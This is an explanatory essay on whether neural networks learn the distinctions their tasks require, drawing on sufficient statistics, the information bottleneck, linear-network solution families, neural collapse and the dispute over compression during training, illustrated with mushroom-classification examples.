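# Do neural networks learn the distinctions their tasks require, and how do those distinctions form in training?

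## What would it mean for a network's features to match its task?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through many simple arithmetic steps. Its units are arranged in layers, and each unit takes a weighted sum of the activity in the layer before it and passes that sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The weights are adjustable. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2021) gives a count of about 23 million weights for one moderately sized image classifier.

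Engineers choose an objective, or loss, which is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data, such as the error in predicting a picture's label or the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Gradient descent then sets the weights by repeatedly making small changes to them in the direction that reduces the loss most. The loss depends only on the outputs, so it doesn't specify what the layers between input and output compute.

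A layer's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces in that layer. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes in its activity, often as a direction in the space of activations, though researchers disagree about what counts as a feature. In *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning*, Ruan, Liu and Jordan (2025) describe a widely believed explanation of deep learning's success, that networks extract task-relevant features from raw data without manual engineering. Testing this explanation requires a definition of "task-relevant" that does not depend on what a particular network learned.

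### The distinctions a task requires

Let x be an input, y the label to predict, and p(y|x) the probability of each label given that input. Two inputs x and x' belong to the same cell of the task partition when p(y|x) = p(y|x') for every y. For example, if the task is to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, two mushrooms of different colours share a cell when they have exactly the same chance of being poisonous. If their chances differ, the task requires the network to tell them apart. For a model of text, x is the text so far and y is what comes next.

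This grouping is the coarsest one that loses nothing the task needs. To see why, think of the activity in some layer as a code z for the input. The later layers receive only the code, so they must give the same output to all inputs that share it. *Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (2026) starts from the same observation: an encoder's code divides the inputs into cells, and the decoder makes one prediction per cell. When a cell contains inputs with different label probabilities, the best available prediction is their average. Domb (2026), in *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal*, restates the price of that averaging in a compact form:

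average of D( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z) ) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the code is known. The left side is never negative, and it is zero only if p(y|z) equals p(y|x) for every input that occurs. A code that makes it zero must therefore determine p(y|x), which means that each of the code's cells lies inside one cell of the task partition, though the code may divide a task cell into several.

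For example, suppose two equally common inputs have probabilities 0.55 and 0.95 of being poisonous. A code that merges them forces a prediction of 0.75 for both, which raises the average loss by about 0.17 bits per input.

In statistics, a statistic is any function of the data, and it is sufficient for y if it carries as much information about y as the full input does. The input itself is therefore sufficient, although, as Shwartz-Ziv remarks, such a statistic only copies the data and extracts nothing. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. The map from x to its cell in the task partition is minimal in this sense, a classical result for which Domb gives a self-contained proof. A minimal sufficient representation therefore induces the task partition and nothing finer.

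Researchers in quite different fields have arrived at the same partition. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, came to it from the physics of complex systems. Their partition predicts the output as well as any grouping of the inputs can, and it has the lowest entropy (roughly, the fewest yes/no questions needed to name a cell) of all the groupings that predict equally well. Prediction has to come first, because minimising entropy first would put every input in a single cell. They also noticed that the philosopher Wesley Salmon had described essentially the same partition decades before, in a theory of scientific explanation. Räz (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance*, later published a proof that Salmon's partitions and minimal sufficient statistics are equivalent.

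The definition by p(y|x) does assume something about the loss. It fits the log loss, which penalises a network according to the probability it gave to the label that actually occurred, and which is the standard choice for training classifiers. Other losses need less. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, works this out in general: two inputs belong together when the same output is optimal for both, so the partition depends on the loss as well as on the data. Zero-one loss, which counts wrong labels, requires only the most probable class, and under it the inputs with probabilities 0.55 and 0.95 fall into one cell. Squared loss requires the average value of y. Log loss requires the whole distribution. (Ties cause some trouble. If outputs a and b are equally good for one input, that input can join a neighbour that needs a or a neighbour that needs b,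 and no single coarsest partition exists. Log loss has one best output per input, so the problem does not arise there.)

Sevetlidis also built an artificial data set with ten kinds of input, for which the partitions are known exactly. Five kinds have probabilities of a positive label from 0.55 to 0.95, and the other five mirror them from 0.45 down to 0.05. A code that records only whether a positive label is more likely than not classifies as accurately as possible, but its log loss is 0.562 against an optimum of 0.504 (in natural-log units). A code that identifies all ten kinds reaches the optimum. The same code can therefore match the task exactly under one loss but merge inputs that it needs to separate under another.

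For real data, the exact partition is often too fine to be very useful. If p(y|x) varies smoothly from photograph to photograph, hardly any two photographs have exactly the same value, and almost every input gets its own cell. The usual remedy is the information bottleneck, a method that balances the number of bits in the code against how much information the code gives about y. Domb describes its solutions as a soft clustering, in which inputs with similar predictions tend to receive the same code. Another objection to strict minimality, raised by Cvitkovic and Koliander (2019) in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning*, is that the classical definition compares a representation with every function of it, including functions that no practical network could compute. They propose comparing only within the class of functions that a given network can compute. The exact partition is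 still useful as an ideal for judging approximations, and one can compute it exactly in small constructed tasks.

The classes that a task requires a network to distinguish may not have names. *Exact Minimum Field Partition for One-Step Prediction* (2026) contrasts features that a researcher picks in advance with a partition derived from the prediction target. Picked features are easy to interpret, but they may separate every state of the system from every other or miss a distinction that prediction needs. The derived partition avoids both faults by construction. In the paper's small model of five interacting agents, it has 692 classes, and there is no guarantee that any simple description fits them.

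### One feature and several

A single feature divides the inputs in one way, such as into smelly and odourless mushrooms. Several features together give the common refinement of their divisions, in which two inputs share a cell only if they agree on every feature. A set of features can therefore match a task even if no single feature in the set does. For example, a task might require a network to tell both whether a mushroom is poisonous and which of two colours it is, when only smell indicates poison. A smell feature alone merges mushrooms of different colours, and a colour feature alone merges poisonous mushrooms with harmless ones. Together, the two features give exactly the four cells that the task requires.

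A feature can be uninformative on its own but informative in combination with another. Ruan and colleagues define a task's relevant features as the smallest set of input variables that suffices to predict the output, and they treat variables that matter only through interactions separately. Suppose a mushroom were poisonous when it had either a smell or spots but not both. Knowing only whether it had a smell, or only whether it had spots, would leave the chance of poison at one half, but knowing both would determine whether it was poisonous. A researcher who scored each of such a network's features against the label separately would discard the two features needed to predict it.

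### Two measures and eight mushrooms

A network's code can fail to match the task partition in two ways. It can treat alike two inputs that the task requires it to tell apart, which is a merging error, or tell apart two inputs that the task treats alike, which is an excess distinction. Conditional entropy measures both. Let T be the cell of the task partition that contains an input, and let Z be the network's code for that input. H(T|Z), the uncertainty about the task cell given the code, measures merging, and H(Z|T), the uncertainty about the code given the task cell, measures excess. The code matches the task if and only if both are zero.

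In a simple example, there are eight equally likely mushrooms, one for each combination of smell (present or absent), spots (present or absent) and colour (red or white). Mushrooms with a smell are poisonous and the rest are safe, whatever their spots or colour. The task partition therefore has two cells, one with the four poisonous mushrooms and one with the four safe ones.

| Code | Cells | Merging errors (bits) | Excess distinctions (bits) |
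|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Smell, colour | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Smell, spots, colour | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Spots | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "Smell and spots" | 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Same code for all | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The code that records smell and colour is enough to tell whether something is poisonous, so it has 0 bits of merging. But it also separates red from white within each task cell, which is one yes/no distinction more than the task needs. The code that records only spots has both faults, since it gives no information about poison and makes a distinction the task doesn't need.

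"Smell and spots" is a single feature that is active only when a mushroom has both properties. It is active for two mushrooms, both poisonous, so no uncertainty remains about those two. It is inactive for the other six, of which two are poisonous, and a one-in-three chance carries 0.918 bits of uncertainty. Since the feature is inactive in three quarters of cases, the average uncertainty is 0.69 bits. Knowing whether a mushroom is poisonous leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the feature, because the feature is always inactive for harmless mushrooms (zero bits) and active for half of the poisonous ones (one bit). A decoder that gave the most common answer for each value of the feature would call all six remaining mushrooms harmless and be wrong about two of the eight.

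A second feature, "smell without spots", scores just as badly on its own, with a merging error of 0.69 bits and an excess of 0.5 bits. Together, the two features divide the mushrooms into three cells, which lowers the merging error to 0 and leaves the excess at 0.5 bits. A network that has split the concept of a smelly mushroom in two therefore looks poor when its features are inspected one at a time, but nearly perfect when they are inspected together.

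Both measures have limits. H(T|Z) counts every lost distinction between equally common cells the same, however little it matters for the loss. Merging two equally likely inputs with probabilities 0.55 and 0.95 adds one bit to this measure, and so does merging 0.55 with 0.56, although the second merger raises the log loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Continuous activations cause another problem, because a deterministic network with continuous inputs can give almost every input its own code. Cvitkovic and Koliander point out that the mutual information between a continuous input and its representation is then infinite. H(Z|T) has the same problem. Researchers get around it by sorting the activations into bins or adding noise, and either choice affects the result.

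A low H(T|Z) is weak evidence by itself. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025), a study of how to identify probabilistic codes in brains and networks, illustrates this with a "copycat" network that merely passes its inputs through. Such a network can support equally good performance, so the paper proposes testing for minimality as well. Greater width also makes sufficiency easier to achieve. *A Graph Sufficiency Perspective for Neural Networks* (2025) proves, under regularity conditions, that the final layer becomes sufficient in the limit as all layers grow wider. The choice of layer to measure matters too. Where each layer is a function of the one before, later layers can lose distinctions but never recover them, so merging errors never decrease with depth and excess distinctions never increase. It would therefore be unsurprising to find colour in the first layer of the mushroom network,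 but its presence just before the output would need an explanation.

### Present, well arranged, in use

Both measures depend on the information in a code, not on how the code arranges it. Mutual information stays the same under any invertible recoding, and so do these two entropies when the code is discrete. Suppose two units carry the (smell, colour) code, one for smell and one for red. The four kinds of mushroom then sit at the corners of a square, and a straight line separates the smelly ones from the rest. If we replace the first unit with one that is active when exactly one of the two properties is present, smell can still be worked out from the pair, and the scores remain 0 and 1. But the smelly mushrooms now occupy opposite corners of the square and no straight line separates them from the rest, so a layer that computes only weighted sums cannot identify the poisonous ones. "The features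 match the task" can therefore mean three things.

The weakest claim is that the information is present. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen property from a network's activity. Sevetlidis trained image classifiers on photographs of animals and plants from 277 species in 40 families. A linear probe could name the species with 42.9% accuracy from a network trained only to name the family, while a control with shuffled labels stayed below 1%. Reducing the representation from 512 numbers to 64 lowered the probe's accuracy to 31.5%. The species distinctions exceed what the task requires, but the family training did not create them. All the networks started from a model already trained on other images, and a probe on that starting model reached 46.2%. Sevetlidis notes that a failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the property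 may be absent or may be encoded in a form that the probe cannot read. In the example of the square with its opposite corners, the property is present but no linear probe can read it.

A stronger claim is that the geometry reflects the task, with inputs from the same cell close together, inputs from different cells far apart, and perhaps more distance between cells whose predictions differ more. In Domb's account of the ideal encoder, an input's natural coordinates are its label probabilities, so inputs with similar predictions lie close together. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, gives a related account in which concepts correspond to clusters of activation patterns, which are the cells of a partition of a hidden layer. An exact match in information does not guarantee any such arrangement.

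The strongest claim is that the network uses the distinction, meaning that its output depends on it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age, as an example of information that needs no cognitive system. The paper argues that a system can have high mutual information with a variable even if none of its states plays a functional role that depends on that variable. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion from earlier philosophical work that requires the system to use the information its activations carry about a property to perform the task. A second criterion requires that the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property, for example by coding a smelly mushroom as odourless. The paper drops the second criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation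 explain nothing by themselves, and objects that tying the criteria to a task makes them less general. That loss of generality matters little here, because a match between features and a task is relative to the task anyway. To test for use, researchers need to intervene by changing the network's internal activity and observing how the output responds. No one intervened in the species experiment, so the 42.9% shows that the distinction is present in the network but not whether the network uses it.

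### Which task?

The task partition belongs to the objective as written, together with the true distribution of the data. What the designers wanted may be something else. Suppose a grower wants to keep customers from being poisoned and trains a network on an expert's labels, and the expert calls one harmless smelly variety poisonous out of caution. The objective then requires the network to file that variety with the poisonous ones, and a network that does so has made no error by the measures above, whatever the grower thinks of it. A milder gap opens in ordinary classification. The designer typically cares about the right label, which under zero-one loss needs only a coarse partition, while the log loss that actually drives the training requires calibrated probabilities and thus a finer one. Distinctions that look superfluous to the designer may be exactly what the loss calls for. They may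 also serve a different task. In the setting of *Communication Complexity of Universal Features* many tasks share one code, and a distinction that is excess for one can be required by another. (For an agent that acts, the outputs also influence which inputs arrive next, which a fixed set of labelled examples does not capture.)

Finite training data create a different kind of gap. Sevetlidis states that the theory describes the full population, not learning from samples. In a sample, each photograph usually appears once with one label, so the loss on the sample is lowest when the network predicts that label with certainty, even if the label's true probability is 0.55. The sample also has no labels for inputs outside it. In Räz's terms, labelled examples are only part of a concept's extension (the things that fall under it), so they leave the concept underdetermined. Where a person sees a plane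 in a picture of a hangar, the network may have learned to detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

If the training set contains only the two mushrooms with both smell and spots and the two with neither, a network that codes smell and a network that codes spots fit the data equally well. However long training on those four examples continues, the loss provides no basis for choosing between the two networks. They disagree on all four mushrooms missing from the training set.

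## Does minimising the loss force a network to form the task's partition?

With only four training mushrooms, a network that codes smell and one that codes spots could have the same loss. More data would separate the two, but even unlimited data would not fully determine which distinctions the hidden layers make, because the loss depends on those layers only through the outputs. If each input has a single best output, a network at the lowest possible loss has no merging errors, since inputs that share a code also share an output. The network can still make excess distinctions. For example, a hidden layer may record the colour of every mushroom without changing the loss, as long as the later layers give colour no influence on the output.

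Minimising the loss therefore forces a network's code to separate inputs that the task distinguishes. Whether the code also merges inputs that the task treats alike depends on what else acts on the weights during training.

### Four families of solutions

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full range of possibilities for a very simple network with one hidden layer. It computes

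ŷ = W₂W₁x

where the matrix W₁ turns the input x into hidden activity h = W₁x, and the matrix W₂, the readout, turns h into the output. There is no nonlinear function in between, so the network can compute only what a single matrix could, but it still has a hidden layer whose contents can vary. The loss is the mean squared error. Braun and colleagues describe every pair of matrices that minimises it, however a network might have arrived there.

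For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ rotates, stretches or shears the hidden activity without changing the output. The network also has freedom in how it treats parts of the input that vary in the data but do not help predict the output. It can carry these into the hidden layer, and even mix them with the useful parts, as long as the readout can remove them. For example, if the task is to output x₁ and ignore x₂, one hidden unit could compute x₁ + x₂ and another could compute x₂, and the readout could recover x₁ by subtracting the second from the first.

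Braun and colleagues divide the solutions that minimise the loss into four families according to what else each solution minimises. "Size" in the table means the sum of squared entries.

| Family | Also minimises | Do the data fix the similarities between inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map W₂W₁ | No |
| Minimum representation norm | Size of the hidden activity plus size of W₂ | Yes |
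| Minimum weight norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Yes |

The similarity of two inputs here is the dot product of their hidden activities, which is large when both patterns are strong and point the same way. Neuroscientists often compare brains with networks by comparing their tables of these similarities. In the two minimum-norm families, the training data determine the hidden activity except for a possible rotation or reflection, which doesn't change any of the similarities. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific. General and least-squares solutions allow almost any pattern of similarities, so they call those representations task-agnostic.

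Braun and colleagues show how loose "almost any" is with a task that has 16 items, such as a pea, arranged in a hierarchy of living things and objects. The network receives each item as a random vector and must output 31 numbers that give the item's place in the hierarchy. They chose first-layer weights that made the hidden activity form a picture of an elephant, then ran gradient descent on both layers until the loss reached its minimum. The trained network solved the task, and its hidden activity still formed an elephant. In the solution with the smallest representation norm, items closer together in the hierarchy had more similar codes. In the solution with the smallest weight norm, the similarities between codes reflected both the hierarchy and the accidental similarities between input vectors.

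The elephant code makes exactly the distinctions the task requires, because all 16 items have different places in the hierarchy and each has its own code. The arrangement of those codes is arbitrary, so the elephant counts against the claim that a network's geometry must reflect its task. The solution families also differ in how they treat excess distinctions, which come from irrelevant parts of the input. The formulas for both minimum-norm families imply that two training inputs share a code exactly when the network gives them the same output, because the hidden layer contains only directions that the readout uses. For squared loss, grouping inputs this way gives the task's partition if the network can represent the best output for every input. General and least-squares solutions guarantee only that inputs with different outputs have different codes.

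This freedom complicates comparisons between networks. Braun and colleagues simulated networks that drifted among solutions to small random tasks. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start of the drift soon gave large errors, although the network's output had not changed. How well one network's hidden activity predicted another's depended mainly on which families the two networks came from, and much less on whether the networks computed the same function.

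### Which kinds of robustness favour a minimal code

One might expect that a network which generalises well, or copes with noisy inputs, must have discarded what is irrelevant. A network with two hidden units is enough to show that it need not. The task is again y = x₁, and both inputs are equally likely to be 1 or −1, independently of each other. Compare two networks:

A: W₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], W₂ = [1, 0]

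B: W₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 5]], W₂ = [1, 0]

A and B both output x₁ without error. In A, the second hidden unit is always zero, and the code has two cells, as the task requires. In B, the second unit equals 5x₂, which the readout multiplies by zero. B's code has four cells, with no merging error and one bit of excess. The distances in B's hidden layer also match the task badly. The input (1, 1) is 10 units from (1, −1), which needs the same output, but only 2 units from (−1, 1), which needs a different one.

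No test on new data can distinguish A from B, because the output depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is [1, 0] in both. Braun and colleagues prove a more general result. In the solutions that do best on a second data set, W₂W₁ equals the least-squares map plus a correction for directions in which the first data set never varied. This condition constrains only the product, so the hidden layer remains nearly free. Low generalisation error in a two-layer linear network therefore gives no evidence about whether the representation is task-specific.

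Adding noise to the inputs does not force the network to form the partition either. If independent noise of variance σ² reaches both inputs, each network's output also has noise of variance σ². In general, the error this noise adds grows with the size of W₂W₁, so requiring robustness to input noise selects the least-squares family, which includes networks like B.

Noise in the weights is different. Suppose each readout weight fluctuates with variance s². The readout then no longer multiplies the second unit by exactly zero, and the variance of the output is

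A: s²·x₁²

B: s²·(x₁² + 25x₂²)

With inputs of 1 and −1, these come to s² and 26s². Noise in the first-layer weights harms both networks equally, because it passes through the same readout. Braun and colleagues show that, in general, with suitably scaled noise in both layers, the expected loss grows with the size of the hidden activity plus the size of the readout weights, because hidden activity multiplies errors in the readout and readout weights multiply errors in the first layer. The minimum representation-norm solutions, which include A but not B, minimise this sum, so only they are the most robust to weight noise.

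A penalty on large weights has a similar effect. The squared weights sum to 2 in A and 27 in B. Without a penalty, B is already at the minimum of the loss, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the weight of 5 unchanged. Weight decay, a common practice, adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. If the multiple is 0.005 and the step size is 0.1, the weight of 5 shrinks by a thousandth per step and halves about every 700 steps, because only the penalty acts on it. This eventually removes the excess distinction. The two useful weights shrink only until their product is 0.99, which makes the output one per cent too small.

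Braun and colleagues could not give a complete account of solutions for nonlinear networks, so they tested particular alterations. They trained a network to classify MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The network had 1,024 hidden rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. They then adjusted the network until its hidden activity for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while every training image kept its predicted class. They also tested alterations that preserve the output exactly on the data, such as adding units with random incoming weights and no outgoing ones, like the second unit of B. None of these alterations raised the test error when there was almost no noise. When noise was added to the weights, networks with added or rescaled units deteriorated faster than the originals, though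 those with duplicated units deteriorated less because the duplicates' errors partly averaged out.

These experiments show that the alternatives exist, but the researchers built them by hand. The original MNIST networks, trained from small initial weights, already had task-specific representations. Braun and colleagues note that this fits a common view that gradient descent favours certain solutions, such as those with small weights, even when the loss includes no penalty on the weights. So a network's starting point and any penalty on its weights may bring it close to the task partition, but the loss alone does not.

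### Neural collapse

A classifier can show a particularly strong form of this tendency, called neural collapse. Late in training, after the network labels every training example correctly, the examples of each class converge to a single point in the last hidden layer. The points for different classes spread out at equal angles around their common centre, and each class's readout weights line up with its point. On the training set, this code has one cell per class, so it keeps no distinctions within a class.

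The formula for minimum representation-norm solutions produces this arrangement in a simple case. Suppose there are eight photographs of mushrooms, four poisonous and four safe, and the target is (1, 0) for poisonous and (0, 1) for safe. Suppose also that the photographs are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), so the first layer can map each one to any point in the hidden space. The similarity between two photographs is then 0.5 if they have the same label and 0 if they do not, so the hidden activity for poisonous mushrooms is at right angles to that for safe ones. A photograph's similarity to itself is also 0.5, so photographs with the same label must have identical hidden activity, whatever the mushrooms' colour or spots.

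The derivation assumes a layer that can move every training example independently, and pressure towards small activity and small readout weights. Without that pressure, the elephant solutions fit the data just as well. The derivation also shows that collapse produces the partition by training label. If two mushrooms with chances of 0.55 and 0.95 of being poisonous both happen to carry the label "poisonous", collapse merges them, which is an error under the log loss. A fully collapsed layer can therefore make merging errors even when it has no excess distinctions.

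The formula does not give the position of a ninth photograph. If the new photograph contains anything that the eight training photographs did not, the minimum representation norm does not determine the first layer's response to that part, so the network may map the photograph somewhere other than the two points.

### The dispute over compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) made a much more ambitious claim in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. They argued that ordinary training compresses representations towards the minimal sufficient one without any penalty. If they were right, gradient descent would move a network towards the task's partition even though minimising the loss doesn't require it.

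Their experiment was small enough for them to know the right partition in advance. The input consisted of 12 binary values, one for each of 12 points on a sphere, which gives 4,096 patterns. The label depended only on properties that stay the same when the sphere rotates, so the patterns fell into 64 groups, and these groups formed the minimal sufficient partition. Naming one of the 4,096 patterns takes 12 bits, whereas naming one of 64 groups takes at most 6. (Since the labels were almost deterministic, a single bit for the more probable label would already carry nearly all the useful information.)

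They trained networks with up to seven hidden layers of tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. To measure information, they sorted each unit's activity into 30 equal bins, then tracked each layer's mutual information with the input and with the label. Both rose at first. Then, over a much longer period, information about the input fell while information about the label stayed high. A layer that loses information about the input but keeps its information about the label makes fewer excess distinctions.

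Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these the fitting and compression phases, and proposed a cause. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each step from a sample of the data, so its steps are partly random. Once the training error is small, the random part dominates and the weights diffuse randomly. They argued that this diffusion erases information not needed to predict the label, and believed this was largely why deep networks do not overfit.

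In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues disputed the two phases, the link with generalisation and the role of randomness. They ran the original code and reproduced the compression. When they replaced the tanh units with ReLUs, information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU networks in larger networks trained on MNIST, using a different method of estimating information.

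They traced the difference to how mutual information behaves in a deterministic network. If no two of the 4,096 patterns produce exactly the same activity in a layer, the activity identifies the pattern, and the mutual information is 12 bits both before and after training, however the network has rearranged the patterns. (With continuous inputs it is generally infinite throughout.) The measured value can change only because researchers bin the activity or assume noise, so the changes depend on that choice. For example, doubling a ReLU layer's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged but spreads the activity over twice as many bins of a fixed width.

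A model with one hidden unit shows how binning a unit's activity can produce compression. The input comes from a bell curve, and the unit multiplies it by a weight w and applies tanh. When w is small, activity stays near zero and occupies few of the 30 bins. As w grows, the activity spreads out and the measured information rises, though it cannot exceed log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. When w is very large, nearly every input drives the unit to −1 or 1, so almost all the activity lies in the two end bins and the information falls to about 1 bit. With a ReLU, half the inputs give zero and the rest keep spreading out, so the information never falls. The calculation uses no labels, so growing weights are enough to produce the fall with tanh, whatever the task.

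Other experiments tested whether randomness in the training steps causes compression and whether compression helps a network generalise. Tanh networks compressed just as much when Saxe and colleagues computed each step from the whole training set, which leaves no randomness in the steps. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data overfitted while they compressed, and some linear networks generalised well without compressing.

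According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), an exact analysis of networks whose activity takes only a limited set of values, the reply to Saxe and colleagues in the public review was that they "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". That does not answer their main objection. For the linear networks, they calculated the information exactly after assuming a certain amount of noise, and they objected that the networks contain no such noise. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had already warned that mutual information does not distinguish a simple rule from an arbitrary relabelling of the inputs. They addressed this by making the labels slightly random, but that does not make the hidden layers random.

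The later evidence is divided. *Information Bottleneck* cites a survey in which six studies observed a compression phase, six did not and nine had mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv is an author of one of the six that did not, but his 2021 thesis still describes a fast fitting phase followed by slow compression. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) agrees with Saxe and colleagues and attributes the phase to units whose output levels off at both ends. The 2023 review *To Compress or Not to Compress* calls the results for supervised networks inconsistent.

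But saturation cannot be the whole explanation. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, used bins that adapt to the range of the activity and found compression in networks whose units do not saturate. The amount of compression varied widely between networks that differed only in their starting weights. A penalty on squared weights increased compression significantly, as one would expect from the example of A and B. Only compression in the last layer correlated with better generalisation.

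Saxe and colleagues also found something that survives their own criticism. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that contributed only noise. Total information about the input did not fall. But information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, during the same period in which the network was learning to use the other 30. So training can reduce excess distinctions when a task has clearly useless inputs, without a separate phase and without any sign of it in the total. (The measurement still assumes noise, so "fell" here means that the irrelevant signals became small relative to that noise.)

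### Destroying information and ignoring it

In network B, x₂ is fully present in the hidden layer but has no effect on the output. In the earlier network with units x₁ + x₂ and x₂, a change in x₂ moves both units by the same amount, so the readout's subtraction cancels it. In both cases the irrelevant information lies along a direction that the readout ignores, in the readout's null space. *When sufficiency is insufficient* calls this readout compression and reserves "representational compression" for cases like A, in which later layers cannot recover x₂.

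The paper tested what small networks encode in their hidden layers. In one task, two groups of 50 simulated neurons respond noisily to the same quantity, and a network with 200 hidden units estimates that quantity. The strength of each group's response also varies from trial to trial. In another task, the groups respond to different quantities, and the network estimates the sum of those quantities. The researchers then trained one kind of probe on the hidden layer to reconstruct the original inputs and another to recover the posterior, which is the probability of each possible value of the quantity given the inputs.

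The trained networks made good estimates, and probes could recover the posterior reasonably well. But probes could also reconstruct the inputs about as well as they could from the "copycat" network, which passes its inputs on. With 200 hidden units for 100 inputs, the networks had plenty of room to keep this information, but that was not the only reason they kept it. The paper also describes recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, that were trained to track a changing quantity through 40 noisy measurements. These had 13 hidden units, and in one version only 5. They lost some information about older measurements but kept far more than the optimal method does, and their codes became less compressed during training.

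When the networks had to generalise to response strengths beyond those in training, the hidden layer first supported a good posterior and then gradually lost information. By the end, the networks estimated the average value of the quantity well but behaved as if their uncertainty were the same on every trial. They were trained to minimise squared error, which requires only the average, so discarding the uncertainty was not a merging error under that objective and moved them closer to their task partition. The paper counts it as a failure because its standard is the full posterior. The finding that the inputs remained recoverable in the other conditions holds under either standard, since both the average and the posterior leave out much of the input.

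The evidence for readout compression was also mixed, again because the paper tested for the posterior. If a network had represented the posterior in a separate part of its activity, a linear probe should have recovered it nearly as well as a more powerful nonlinear probe. In the summing task, the gap between the two probes was about the same after training as before it, and the tracking task showed little sign of a separate representation. The loss, however, scores each network's output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. Once the network's estimates are right, anything irrelevant in that layer must have no effect on the sum, either because the weights ignore it or because its contributions cancel.

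Minimising the loss thus forces a network to ignore irrelevant information by the time it produces an output, but does not force it to destroy that information earlier. The paper points out that keeping the information can be an advantage if nobody knows what a later task will need. A grower who later wanted to sort mushrooms by colour could train a new readout on a network that had only ignored colour. If the hidden layer had destroyed the colour information, the grower would have to retrain the layers below the readout.

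## Which distinctions do trained classifiers keep, discard or substitute?

A network can keep irrelevant information in its hidden layers without increasing the loss, so only experiments can show whether ordinary training removes it. The clearest experiments use tasks whose partition of the inputs researchers know in advance, often because they made the task by merging familiar categories. For example, researchers might train a network to sort photographs from ten classes into two groups of five, then check whether its last layer still separates all ten classes.

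### Usable information

Attempts to measure mutual information in trained networks had run into a dispute over binning and noise. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, avoided it by measuring what a second network can extract from a layer. They trained a small decoder to predict some quantity Y from the layer's activity Z and defined the usable information as

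I_u(Z;Y) = H(Y) − L

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y without the layer, and L is the decoder's log loss on examples outside its training set. If Y is one of ten equally common classes, H(Y) is 3.32 bits, so a decoder with a loss of 2.32 bits extracts 1 usable bit. Usable information is a lower bound on mutual information, because a decoder may miss some of the information in the layer. A value of zero means only that this kind of decoder could extract nothing. Usable information can increase from one layer to the next, because a later layer may make the information easier to decode.

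Kleinman and colleagues first used the measure on a task from neuroscience. A subject sees a checkerboard of red and green squares with one red target and one green target, and must reach for the target in the board's dominant colour. The targets swap sides at random, so a network has to combine the dominant colour with the targets' positions to choose left or right. The task partition has two cells, left and right. Once a layer encodes the direction, the network no longer needs the colour, so colour is an excess distinction in that layer.

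Kleinman and colleagues trained a small network on this task with no penalty on its weights. After 100 epochs (passes through the training data), its last layer held 1 bit of usable information about direction and almost none about colour. Larger networks trained on versions of the task with ten or twenty colours gave similar results, though a little colour information remained with twenty. Kleinman and colleagues also report that, in monkeys performing the task, a motor area of the brain had minimal sufficient representations, which keep only the information the task requires.

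The results depended heavily on the starting weights. When the researchers trained networks to report the colour for 20 epochs before switching to direction, the last layer still held some colour information at the end of training. Longer training on colour led to less minimal codes and lower accuracy on new examples. With ten or more colours, all the networks fitted their training examples perfectly, so training accuracy could not be used to identify which ones had kept colour information.

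Kleinman and colleagues then used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten numbered classes, and labelled each photograph only as odd or even. Aeroplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships were even, while cars, cats, dogs, horses and trucks were odd. A code that records only this label gives exactly 1 bit about the ten classes, because it narrows ten possibilities to five, so a code that gives more than 1 bit keeps excess distinctions.

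A ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers, was trained to predict whether the number of an image's class was odd or even. Information about the odd/even label rose towards 1 bit, as expected. Information about the ten classes also rose, although the training labels didn't include them. It then fell around epoch 100, until the last layer held only as much information about the classes as the odd/even label implies. A plausible reason for the rise is that aeroplanes and frogs share no simple visual property that trucks and cats lack, so recognising the classes helps the network predict the label.

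The fall depended on the batch size, which is the number of images over which each training step averages the gradient, and on the initial learning rate (step size). Information about the classes fell with batches of 64 or 128 but not with 256 or more, and with initial learning rates between 0.05 and 0.1 but not with 0.01 or 0.001. The network with a learning rate of 0.01 kept the classes and was only slightly less accurate on new photographs, at 95.8%, than two networks that had discarded them, at 96.5% and 96.8%.

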